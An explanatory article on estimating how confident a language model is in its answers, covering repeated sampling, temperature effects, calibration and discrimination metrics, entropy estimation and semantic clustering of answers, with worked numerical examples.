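# Using question paraphrasing and repeated sampling to estimate a language model's uncertainty about its answers

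## What it means to ask how sure a language model is

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a piece of text continues. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude use these networks to answer questions, and some of the answers are wrong. Uncertainty estimation means trying to give each answer a confidence score, a number that should rise with the chance that the answer is correct. One group of methods asks the model the same question several times, or in several wordings, and uses the agreement among the answers as the score. The usual purpose is to decide which answers to use. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that replaces any answer scoring below a threshold with "I do not know".

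### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, the text that a user sends, the model computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example that begins "So long and thanks for". The model in the example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it picks "all", the most likely next token is "the", at 0.77. This repeats until the model produces an end-of-text marker or the answer reaches a length limit. The model answers questions in the same way. After a prompt asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is very likely to come next, and "Darwin" is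 very likely to follow "Charles".

Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of a whole answer $y$ of $N$ tokens to a prompt $x$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. The network thus defines a distribution over every possible answer, although a user normally sees just one of them.

The answer a model gives depends on the rule for picking tokens. The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and produces the greedy answer (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024, *Text Generation*). The alternative is sampling, in which the program draws each token at random according to its probability. Each answer drawn this way is a sample, and two samples for the same prompt may differ.

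A setting called temperature controls how much samples vary. The network's raw output for each token is a number called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A tutorial by Machine Learning Mastery gives the formula with temperature $T$ included:

$$\mathbf{p} = \operatorname{softmax}(\mathbf{z}/T), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

This is equivalent to raising each original probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results so they sum to 1. If the four tokens in the textbook example were the whole vocabulary, a temperature of 0.5 would increase the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.58, and a temperature of 2 would lower it to 0.35. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

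The finished text shows none of these probabilities. The word "Darwin" looks the same whether the network gave it 0.99 or 0.35. The writing style gives little indication either, because the network writes fluently even when the facts are wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites tests on legal questions in which leading models presented fabricated court decisions with complete confidence. Models do sometimes hedge or decline to answer, but most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Always guessing therefore scores at least as well as declining to answer, so developers who train for benchmark scores encourage guessing.

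### Three ways to obtain a confidence score

The most direct way to estimate how sure a model is of an answer is to use its token probabilities. Multiplying them penalises long answers, since ten tokens at 0.9 each give a probability of only 0.35. Researchers therefore often take the $N$-th root of the product, where $N$ is the number of tokens, which gives 0.9 again. Wording causes a harder problem. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) observes that "Kigali is the capital of Rwanda" and "The capital of Rwanda is Kigali" are the same answer. The model still splits its probability between these and all the other wordings, so a low probability for one sentence may mean only that the answer can be worded in many ways.

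Token probabilities also measure how likely each token is to come next, rather than whether the answer is correct. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical questions, attributes their unreliability to training, which rewards predicting the next token regardless of whether the finished answer is right. Raw values tend to saturate, so they hardly distinguish good answers from bad ones. In the same study, however, combining the probabilities over the model's full written reasoning gave scores that did separate right answers from wrong ones.

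Many users cannot get these numbers. Companies commonly offer their models as black boxes, where the user sends text to a server and receives text back but cannot see inside the model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, tells them to remove the settings for temperature and token probabilities unless "reasoning effort", the amount of work the model does before it answers, is "none", an option GPT-6 Astra does not support. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave temperature out, and some values return an error. The Chinese company Moonshot AI fixes the temperature for its model Kimi K2.6 and allows one answer per request. Users of these models can still send a question repeatedly, but they have to accept the temperature the company has chosen.

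A second approach, which works on any black-box model, is to ask the model how confident it is. It may reply with a percentage, a phrase such as "highly likely", or a ranked list of guesses with a probability for each. The reply is easy to get but often uninformative. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small post-trained models (models that developers have trained further to follow instructions or earn reward) with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a numeric score or a ranked list can be better calibrated than raw token probabilities in post-trained models. It adds that the result changes with the wording of the prompt and that prompting alone does not reliably fix overconfidence.

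Some methods combine the two. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability of the token "True", which they called P(True). This method requires access to token probabilities, but it estimates how likely the answer is to be correct rather than how likely the model was to word it that way.

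The third approach is to measure how much the answers vary. Suppose someone asks a model ten times in what year a certain bridge opened. The agreement rate for an answer is the share of samples that mean the same as that answer. If all ten samples give 1932, the agreement rate for 1932 is 1.0. If six give 1932, three give 1934 and one gives 1928, it is 0.6. The ten requests can also word the question differently, to test whether the answer changes with the phrasing. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) states the underlying intuition that a confident model should give stable answers across repeated attempts.

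The bridge example also illustrates a distinction that Xia and colleagues draw between uncertainty and confidence. Uncertainty describes the spread of all the answers to a question. Semantic entropy, which measures the spread over different meanings, is an uncertainty score. Confidence applies to a single answer, and in the example it is 0.6 for 1932 and 0.3 for 1934.

Researchers disagree on which of the three sources is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies, some favouring stated confidence, others token probabilities and others agreement. It finds that the best source can change with how researchers set up the comparison, even when the answers stay the same.

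### Calibration and discrimination

There are two common standards for comparing scores. A score is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are correct, so that 70% of answers with a score of 0.7 are correct. A score discriminates if correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Only a finite number of answers is available, so an evaluator sorts them into $M$ bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of correct answers there:

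$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\operatorname{acc}(B_m) - \operatorname{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $\operatorname{acc}$ the share of them that are correct, $\operatorname{conf}$ their average score, and $N$ now the total number of answers. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between each score $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

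$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5 on average.

Six answers are enough to work through all three. Let the correct answers have scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, and the wrong ones 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. For AUROC, pair each correct answer with each wrong one and award a point when the correct answer scores higher:

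| | Wrong, 0.9 | Wrong, 0.5 | Wrong, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The points add up to 7.5 out of 9, so the AUROC is 0.83. The squared distances sum to 1.32, so the Brier score is 0.22. The ECE depends on the bins. With two bins split at 0.5 (a score of exactly 0.5 goes into the lower bin), the lower bin has an average score of 0.4 and no correct answers, and the upper bin has an average score of 0.85 and three of four answers correct. The weighted gap is 0.20. With ten bins of equal width, the same six answers give 0.33. Real evaluations use far more answers, but their ECE still depends on the bins, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins.

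Replacing each score $s$ with $0.9 + 0.1s$ squeezes all the scores into the top tenth of the scale. The correct answers now have scores of 1.0, 0.99 and 0.96, and the wrong ones 0.99, 0.95 and 0.93. The order has not changed, so the scores rank the answers as well as before and the AUROC is still 0.83. But as probabilities the scores are badly wrong, because they average 0.97 while only half the answers are correct. The ECE rises to 0.47, with either two bins or ten, and the Brier score rises to 0.46.

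Scores can also be perfectly calibrated but fail to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. If all six answers get a score of 0.5, the ECE is zero because half of them are correct, but the AUROC is only 0.5 because every pair is a tie. The Brier score, at 0.25, reflects this failure better because it depends on both calibration and discrimination. Kadavath and colleagues used it for that reason when calibration and discrimination gave conflicting results.

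Whether ranking or calibration matters more depends on the use. Someone who wants to send the least certain tenth of answers to a human reviewer needs only a good ranking, but someone weighing the risk of acting on a single answer needs a confidence score that matches how often such answers are correct. Developers publish little information about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the technical reports of nine recent model families or releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they say they may have missed isolated cases.

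### Doubt in the question and doubt in the model

Answers can vary for reasons other than ignorance. Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from the matter itself and epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge. Yang and colleagues use a fair coin as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, because no further training or context would let a model predict heads with a probability better than 50%. Epistemic uncertainty shrinks when the model gets more data or a relevant document to read. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) lists niche technical knowledge and events after training as typical sources of epistemic uncertainty.

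With language models, aleatoric uncertainty comes mostly from ambiguous or open-ended requests. "Who was President Roosevelt's wife?" has at least two good answers, Eleanor and Edith, because there were two Presidents Roosevelt. A model with accurate information about both families may still split its samples between the two names. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) describes such a model as epistemically confident even though it produces several valid responses. A request for a joke is the extreme case, and Yang and colleagues remark that a good model should be able to tell more than one.

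A low agreement rate can come from an ambiguous question or from the model's ignorance, and the rate alone does not show which. The remedies differ, since an ambiguous question needs to be clarified, while a model that lacks the knowledge needs to consult a source or decline to answer. The two are hard to separate in practice. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) aims to measure only epistemic uncertainty, the part due to ignorance. It assumes that its test questions are clean enough for ambiguity to be negligible, but concedes that some may remain. *The Origins of Stochasticity* calls the two-way split too crude for language models, because the prompt itself can add variation that mixes with the model's own. The distinction is still worth keeping, because without it one might treat every disagreement between samples as a likely error.

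### Variation, belief and truth

The phrase "how sure the model is" can refer to three things, of which only variation in outputs can be counted directly from the samples. This variation depends on the sampling settings as well as on the network. Near a temperature of zero, a model repeats one answer even when two were almost equally probable, although its knowledge hasn't changed.

To say that a model believes something is to make a claim about what goes on inside it. Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a proposition a credence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who attribute credences to these models mean it literally, and that it is at least plausible that such credences exist, though current evidence is inconclusive. They also argue that even if models have credences, the experimental techniques for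 measuring them may not track the facts, in which case most such attributions are false. This concern applies to every method described here. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a 2026 result by Miao and Ungar, who found that the internal signal related to calibration and the one related to stated confidence point in unrelated directions. This is some evidence that a model's stated confidence may differ from what its internal state would support.

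Kadavath and colleagues distinguished whether a given answer is correct from whether the model knows the answer. As a reference value for the second, they used the share of samples at a temperature of 1 that are correct. Computing that share requires an answer key. Because the agreement rate doesn't require one, people can use it on questions whose answers they don't have, but it can also mislead them. If the bridge opened in 1934 and all ten samples give 1932, the agreement rate is 1.0 even though the share of correct samples is zero.

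## Asking the same question several times

To measure agreement, a user sends the same prompt $n$ times at a chosen temperature and reduces each response to a final answer. The user then picks the answer to be judged and counts how many samples match it. If the final answers are $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and the answer to be judged is $a$, the agreement rate is

$$A(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

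where $\mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Every request has to start a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answers may simply repeat them.

In *When Models Hesitate* (2026), Arana, Carandang and colleagues ran this procedure on 130 prompts with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They drew five samples per prompt from each model at a temperature of 0.7. To compare the answers, a short program extracted the final number from each maths solution and the chosen letter from each multiple-choice answer, treating 26 and 26.00 as equal. (Answers in full sentences must be compared by meaning instead.) All five samples agreed in 421 of the 520 prompt-model pairs, and 9.5% of those answers were wrong. In the other 99 pairs, 61.6% of the majority answers were wrong.

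These totals somewhat overstate how well the method works. Thirty of the prompts asked for text that obeys a rule, such as a sentence without digits. For those prompts, the program recorded only whether each response obeyed the rule, so it was grading the responses as well as comparing them. The AUROC was 0.96 on those prompts but only 0.66 on multiple-choice questions and 0.68 on maths.

Arana and colleagues judged the most frequent answer, whereas Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from Any Language Model and Enhancing Their Trustworthiness*, judged the greedy answer and compared it with five samples at a temperature of 1. The greedy answer takes an extra request, but it is chosen without counting the samples. Choosing the most frequent answer from the same samples used to measure its share makes that share too high on average. For example, if a model gives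 each of two answers half the time, the leading answer gets an average of 62% of ten samples.

### From voting to confidence

Repeated sampling first became popular as a way to raise accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted models to write out their reasoning before answering. Greedy decoding produces a single line of reasoning, and one mistake in it can make the answer wrong. Wang and colleagues instead sampled 40 lines of reasoning and took the most common final answer, a method they called self-consistency.

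One problem is to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The greedy answer from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, was 40 miles, but two of the samples reached the correct answer, 25, by different routes. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, voting among the sampled answers raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability of its text gave almost the same accuracy, 74.1%, because those probabilities hardly differed.

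Voting works when wrong answers are more spread out than correct ones. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 40% of samples and each of six wrong answers in 10%. A single sample is right 40% of the time, but a vote over enough samples is almost always right. If the most common answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to choose it.

Wang and colleagues also found that the share of samples giving the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K. They suggested using a low share as a sign that the model is unsure. *Mirror-Consistency* (2024) described this share as the most common way to turn repeated samples into a confidence score.

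Estimating confidence from repeated samples is harder than choosing an answer by vote, because it depends on how large the leading answer's share is, not only on which answer leads. That share is also not the probability that the answer is correct. Arana and colleagues report that accepting only unanimous answers kept 81% of the cases, with 90.5% accuracy. Also accepting answers with four votes out of five kept 94.2%, with 84.2% accuracy. These figures imply that answers with exactly four votes were right less than half the time, despite an agreement rate of 0.8.

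### How temperature changes the agreement rate

Suppose the next token settles the answer, and the model gives one answer a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, the formula squares both numbers and rescales them:

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} = \frac{0.64}{0.68} \approx 0.94$$

Suppose a model answers with a single token, and at a temperature of 1 it gives one answer a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives 0.94 and 0.06. A temperature of 2 takes their square roots before rescaling, which gives 0.67 and 0.33. Ten samples from the same model would then contain on average 9.4, 8 or 6.7 copies of the leading answer at temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 2. When the model reasons before it answers, temperature affects every token of the reasoning, and no simple formula gives the effect on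 the final answer.

Changing the temperature can even reverse which of two questions the model seems more certain about. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, one question has two answers with a probability of 0.5 each, and another has one answer at 0.45 and eleven at 0.05 each. The first question then has the higher top share, 0.5 against 0.45. At a temperature of 0.5, the first question's top share is still 0.5, but the second's rises to 0.88.

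Agreement also depends on which tokens the model is allowed to sample. Top-k sampling allows only the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling only the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With a top-p of 0.75, the model in the example above would give its leading answer every time. An agreement rate can therefore only be interpreted alongside the settings that produced it, and published studies use quite different ones. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, drew ten samples at a temperature of 1 and judged a separate, nearly greedy answer. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, compared every pair among five samples.

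| Study | Samples | Temperature | Answer judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 40 | 0.5 or 0.7 | Most frequent |
| Chen and Mueller | 5 | 1.0 | Greedy |
| McCabe and colleagues | 10 | 1.0 | Separate answer at 0.1 |
| Hobelsberger and colleagues | 5 | 0.7 | None; average over all pairs |
| Arana and colleagues | 5 | 0.7 | Most frequent |

No single temperature is best in general. If it is too low, nearly every question gets unanimous answers and the scores tie, and if it is too high, the samples contain errors that the model would rarely make otherwise. Hobelsberger and colleagues varied the temperature of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, while testing a related score that weights the model's stated confidence by agreement. AUROC usually rose as the temperature increased from very low values to about 0.7, but the best temperature differed between question sets.

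Some current commercial models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, do not let users set the temperature. OpenAI lets developers set it in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna if they turn reasoning off, but turning reasoning off may change the answers themselves as well as their spread. According to *Claude Fable 5.1*, a reference page from Amazon's cloud service, AWS, requests to that model must either set the temperature to 1 or leave it out. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, warns in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any temperature in the request. Someone who asks for 0.2 may therefore believe that the samples come from a narrower distribution than they do.

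Default temperatures also differ between models. Moonshot AI lists a default of 0.6 for its Kimi K2 series, 1.0 for the K2 "thinking" series and 0.0 for the older moonshot-v1 series. At these defaults, moonshot-v1's samples would agree almost perfectly, regardless of the model's uncertainty. If a provider fixes the temperature, users can still compare questions put to the same model, but they usually can't get a greedy answer. Even at a temperature of 1, samples come from the post-trained model's distribution, which can be much narrower than the base model's.

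### What a few samples can show

If the samples are independent, the number that match a given answer follows a binomial distribution, the same distribution as the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this model to decide how many samples it needs to estimate how often a model answers a question correctly. The same reasoning applies to agreement with a fixed answer. If the true probability of that answer is $p$, the standard error of the agreement rate, its typical distance from $p$, is

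$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p = 0.7$, the standard error is 0.145 with 10 samples and 0.065 with 50. A rough 95% interval extends two standard errors on either side of the observed rate, so a rate of 0.7 from ten samples is consistent with true rates from about 0.4 to nearly 1. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

Small samples also miss rare answers. If a model gives an answer with a probability of 0.1, the chance that five samples don't include it is $0.9^5$, or 59%. It takes 29 samples to bring that chance below 5%.

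The standard-error formula fails when all the samples agree, because an observed rate of 1 gives an error of zero. A better approach is to find the highest chance of a different answer that would not make the unanimous result surprising. If that chance is $q$, ten samples all agree with probability $(1-q)^{10}$, which falls to 5% when $q$ is about 0.26. Ten identical answers are therefore still compatible, at the 95% level, with a 26% chance that the next answer will differ.

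| Samples | Standard error when $p = 0.7$ | Chance of missing an answer with probability 0.1 | Largest chance of a different answer compatible with full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.205 | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.145 | 35% | 26% |
| 20 | 0.102 | 12% | 14% |
| 50 | 0.065 | 0.5% | 6% |

These calculations cover only the gap between the samples and the model's own distribution.

### Why entropy from few samples is too low

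The formula for entropy, the measure of spread mentioned earlier, is

$$H = -\sum_{a} p(a)\log p(a)$$

The entropy of a model's answers is zero when one answer has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more answers. The simplest estimate, called the plug-in estimate, uses each answer's share of the samples in place of its true probability. This estimate is too low on average.

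Entropy estimated from a few samples tends to be too low, partly because answers missing from the sample add nothing to the sum. Five samples can contain at most five different answers, so the estimate cannot exceed $\log 5$, or 1.61 with natural logarithms. If the model had ten equally likely answers, the true entropy would be 2.30.

The estimate is too low on average even when no answer is missing from the samples, because chance usually makes the observed shares less even than the true ones. For example, if two answers are equally likely, the true entropy is 0.69. Five samples can split 3–2, 4–1 or 5–0, which gives estimates of 0.67, 0.50 and 0. The average is 0.58 when each estimate is weighted by how often its split occurs.

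Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate the diversity of species from a small catch, and some of the corrections come from their field. The Good–Turing estimate uses the number of answers that appear exactly once, $f_1$, and takes $f_1/n$ as the chance that the next sample will be something new. In the earlier bridge example, where the ten samples split 6–3–1, that chance is 1 in 10. The Chao–Shen estimator multiplies each observed share $\hat p_i$ by the remaining fraction, $\hat C = 1 - f_1/n$, and then increases the weight of rare answers to make up for the ones that the sample probably missed:

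$$\hat H = -\sum_i \frac{\hat C\hat p_i \log(\hat C\hat p_i)}{1-(1-\hat C\hat p_i)^n}$$

For the bridge, this raises the entropy from 0.90 to 1.06.

McCabe and colleagues measured the bias on five models with up to 12 billion parameters. They grouped answers by meaning and compared estimates from 5 to 100 samples with a reference value, which they calculated from 100 samples and the model's token probabilities. The plug-in estimate was too low at the usual sample sizes. With ten samples on biomedical questions, its mean squared error was between 1.64 and 2.04, depending on the model. Their corrected estimator, based on Chao–Shen, reduced this to between 0.69 and 0.83. They caution that grouping mistakes can bias the estimate upward, since splitting one meaning into two raises the entropy.

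No correction removes the bias in every case, and those that reduce it most tend to vary more from one set of samples to the next. In *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) tested a new estimator on 72 artificial distributions. With ten samples, it had the lowest average error on all eight families of distribution when there were more possible answers than samples. The benefit was smaller when they used entropy to detect wrong answers from five language models. Several corrected estimators ranked answers better than the plug-in estimate, but their overall AUROCs differed from one another by less than 0.001. Estimation errors matter less for ranking, which depends only on the order of the scores.

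### How many samples to draw

Experiments on ranking and voting also suggest that the first few samples provide most of the benefit. Chen and Mueller doubled the number of samples from 5 to 10 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using a score that combines agreement with the model's own assessment of its answer. AUROC rose from 0.951 to 0.961 on GSM8K and from 0.769 to 0.802 on commonsense questions, but fell from 0.817 to 0.814 on trivia. Asking for step-by-step reasoning in the samples mattered more on GSM8K, where AUROC was 0.837 without it. For voting, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising up to 40 samples, although 5 or 10 usually gave most of the gain.

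With five samples, however, the winner's share can take only five values, from 0.2 to 1. In the tests by Arana and colleagues, most of the useful information lay in whether all five agreed. Five samples are enough to flag doubtful answers for review, but telling a 70% share from an 85% share takes many more.

### Stopping early

Taking a fixed number of samples wastes requests on easy questions. Adaptive methods count the votes after each new sample and stop once one answer has a clear lead. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes the best-known rule, Adaptive-Consistency, which dates from 2023. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the votes for the two leading answers, and let $\theta$ be the leader's true share of their combined probability. If every value of $\theta$ is equally likely before sampling, $\theta$ follows a $\mathrm{Beta}(v_1+1,\, v_2+1)$ distribution after the votes.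 Sampling stops when the probability that $\theta$ exceeds 0.5 passes a threshold.

With a threshold of 0.95, sampling continues after three identical answers, which give 0.94, and stops after four, which give 0.97. If one answer differs, the leading answer needs six votes, because 5–1 gives 0.94 and 6–1 gives 0.965. Sampling can take far longer when the vote is close. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the leading answers, so halving the gap requires about four times as many samples.

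Later methods use more information than the vote count. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) also gives each sample a confidence score and stops sampling when one answer is probable enough. Across five reasoning benchmarks, this reduced the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7 and kept accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of ordinary voting. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) uses prior information about how often a model's first, second and later choices tend to occur.

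Checking after every sample raises the risk of a false result, because each check is another opportunity to stop when the answers agree by chance. If two answers each have a probability of 0.5, the first four samples agree one time in eight. The rule above would then stop with 97% confidence that one answer is more likely, even though both are equally likely. *CITE* (2026) presents a test for whether an answer is the model's most common one, with an error rate that stays within its limit no matter when sampling stops.

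Early stopping works better for voting than for estimating confidence. Four identical answers may be enough to choose a winner, but the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that the next answer will differ is still 53%. Stopping when one answer is ahead also overstates that answer's share on average. A user who wants to compare agreement rates across questions should therefore draw the same number of samples for each.

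The user also needs to know who runs the stopping rule. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) considers a provider that runs the rule itself and charges for every answer. It shows that a dishonest provider can overcharge the user by generating more answers than necessary, while making each extra answer look as though the rule required it.

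## Comparing answers by meaning and computing a score

Answers written as sentences rarely match word for word, even when they mean the same thing. If a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" in one sample and "It's Paris" in the next, a program that compares the exact text gives "Paris" an agreement rate of only 0.5.

Comparing strings also makes entropy too high. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives an example in which a model writes "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over strings is 0.94 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. A model that gave "Paris", "Rome" and "London" the same probabilities would also score 0.94, despite being much less certain. If the two wordings of Paris count as one answer with a probability of 0.9, the entropy falls to 0.33.

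Counting shared words can misjudge whether two answers mean the same thing. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words in either. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" have a similarity of 0.8, while "The drug is safe" and "It poses no danger" have a similarity of zero. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) tested this measure in *Generating with Confidence* and noted that it ignores word order and can miss negation.

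### Grouping answers by two-way entailment

Kuhn and colleagues instead used an entailment model, which judges how two texts relate. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The model labels each ordered pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and two answers count as having the same meaning if each entails the other. The procedure has four steps:

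1. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own.
2. Take the next answer and compare it with the first member of an existing cluster. Attach the question to both answers, because "Paris" on its own makes no statement that could entail anything. Run the entailment model in both directions.
3. If both labels are "entailment", add the answer to that cluster. Otherwise, try the next cluster.
4. If no cluster matches, start a new one. Repeat until every answer has a cluster.

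Grouping ten answers by meaning takes at most 45 comparisons, each in both directions, and only nine if all the answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, an entailment model with 1.5 billion parameters. It is much smaller than the models that write the answers, so the comparisons add little to the total computation.

The researchers also labelled 300 samples by hand for each of two question sets. The entailment model's judgements were right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and about 95% of the time on questions about a passage. At a sampling temperature of 1.5, many answers were nonsensical strings of words from the passage, and accuracy on 100 hand-checked judgements fell to 61%.

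Comparing each new answer with only one member of a cluster assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that an entailment model sometimes violates this assumption, so the clusters can depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the model matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If B comes first, all three answers end up in one cluster and the entropy is zero. If A comes first, B joins its cluster but C starts a new one, and the entropy is 0.64. The researchers report that this rarely caused a noticeable problem.

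Lin and colleagues used a looser rule for a match, merging two answers if the entailment model gave entailment a higher probability than contradiction in both directions. Under this rule, two answers can match even when "neutral" is the most probable label. Cluster counts are therefore hard to compare between studies that use different rules.

### Language models and embeddings as alternatives

A general-purpose language model can also be used to check whether two answers mean the same thing. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) prompted a model with the question and two answers to check whether the first answer entailed the second. They chose GPT-3.5 for one-sentence answers because its results agreed well with the judgements of human raters. For shorter answers about people's lives, DeBERTa worked better on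 their training data. Using a general-purpose model takes more computation, since comparing ten answers can require up to 90 requests.

Embeddings make these pairwise judgements unnecessary. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with related meanings tend to have similar lists. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) embedded each answer together with its question, then used the k-medoids algorithm to group the embeddings around representative answers. It tried several numbers of clusters and favoured groupings that were compact and well separated. On four open models with about 7 billion parameters each, the scores were competitive with those from entailment clustering.

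This method has two practical drawbacks. Raveendran and colleagues tuned its thresholds separately for each model and question set to get the best AUROC, which requires answers already marked right or wrong. As they describe it, the program tries at least two clusters unless the embeddings are almost identical, so ten differently worded answers with the same meaning would never get an entropy of zero.

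Putting answers with the same meaning in separate groups raises the entropy, while merging answers with different meanings lowers it and makes the model look more certain than it is. Grouping by embeddings risks merging answers such as "1926" and "1929", which are closely related but can't both be right.

Two-way entailment tends to split answers when one is a more specific version of the other. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. One sample gave 1998 and two gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the answers went into separate clusters and the method wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. A language model that applies the two-way test correctly will also split these answers. Whether the split is a mistake depends on the question, because someone who needs the exact day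 has good reason to treat "1998" as a different answer.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is the entropy of the model's answers over meaning clusters. Suppose ten samples name the city where a treaty was signed. Seven name city A in three wordings, which appear three, two and two times. Two name city B in the same words, and one names city C. The entropy over strings is

$$-(0.3\ln 0.3 + 3\times 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 1.56$$

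Grouping the answers by meaning gives shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80$$

Farquhar and colleagues call the version that uses counts discrete semantic entropy. It needs only the text of the answers, so it works on black-box models.

The original version uses sequence probabilities, the probabilities that the model assigns to whole answers. For a question $x$, the probability of a meaning $c$ is the sum over all answers $s$ that express it, and semantic entropy is the entropy of these sums:

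$$P(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}P(s\mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\log P(c\mid x)$$

Nobody can list every possible answer, so both sums must be estimated from samples. Farquhar and colleagues added up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each cluster and rescaled the totals to sum to 1. They used length-normalised probabilities, the $N$-th roots described earlier, so that long answers would not get less weight. They note that length normalisation has worked in some experiments but has little theoretical justification.

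Kuhn and colleagues used a different estimate in 2023, averaging $-\log P(C_i\mid x)$ over the clusters they found and giving each cluster equal weight. With the shares from the treaty example as probabilities, that formula gives 1.42 instead of 0.80, because the single answer naming city C counts as much as the seven naming city A. Two papers can therefore report different values of "semantic entropy" for the same answers.

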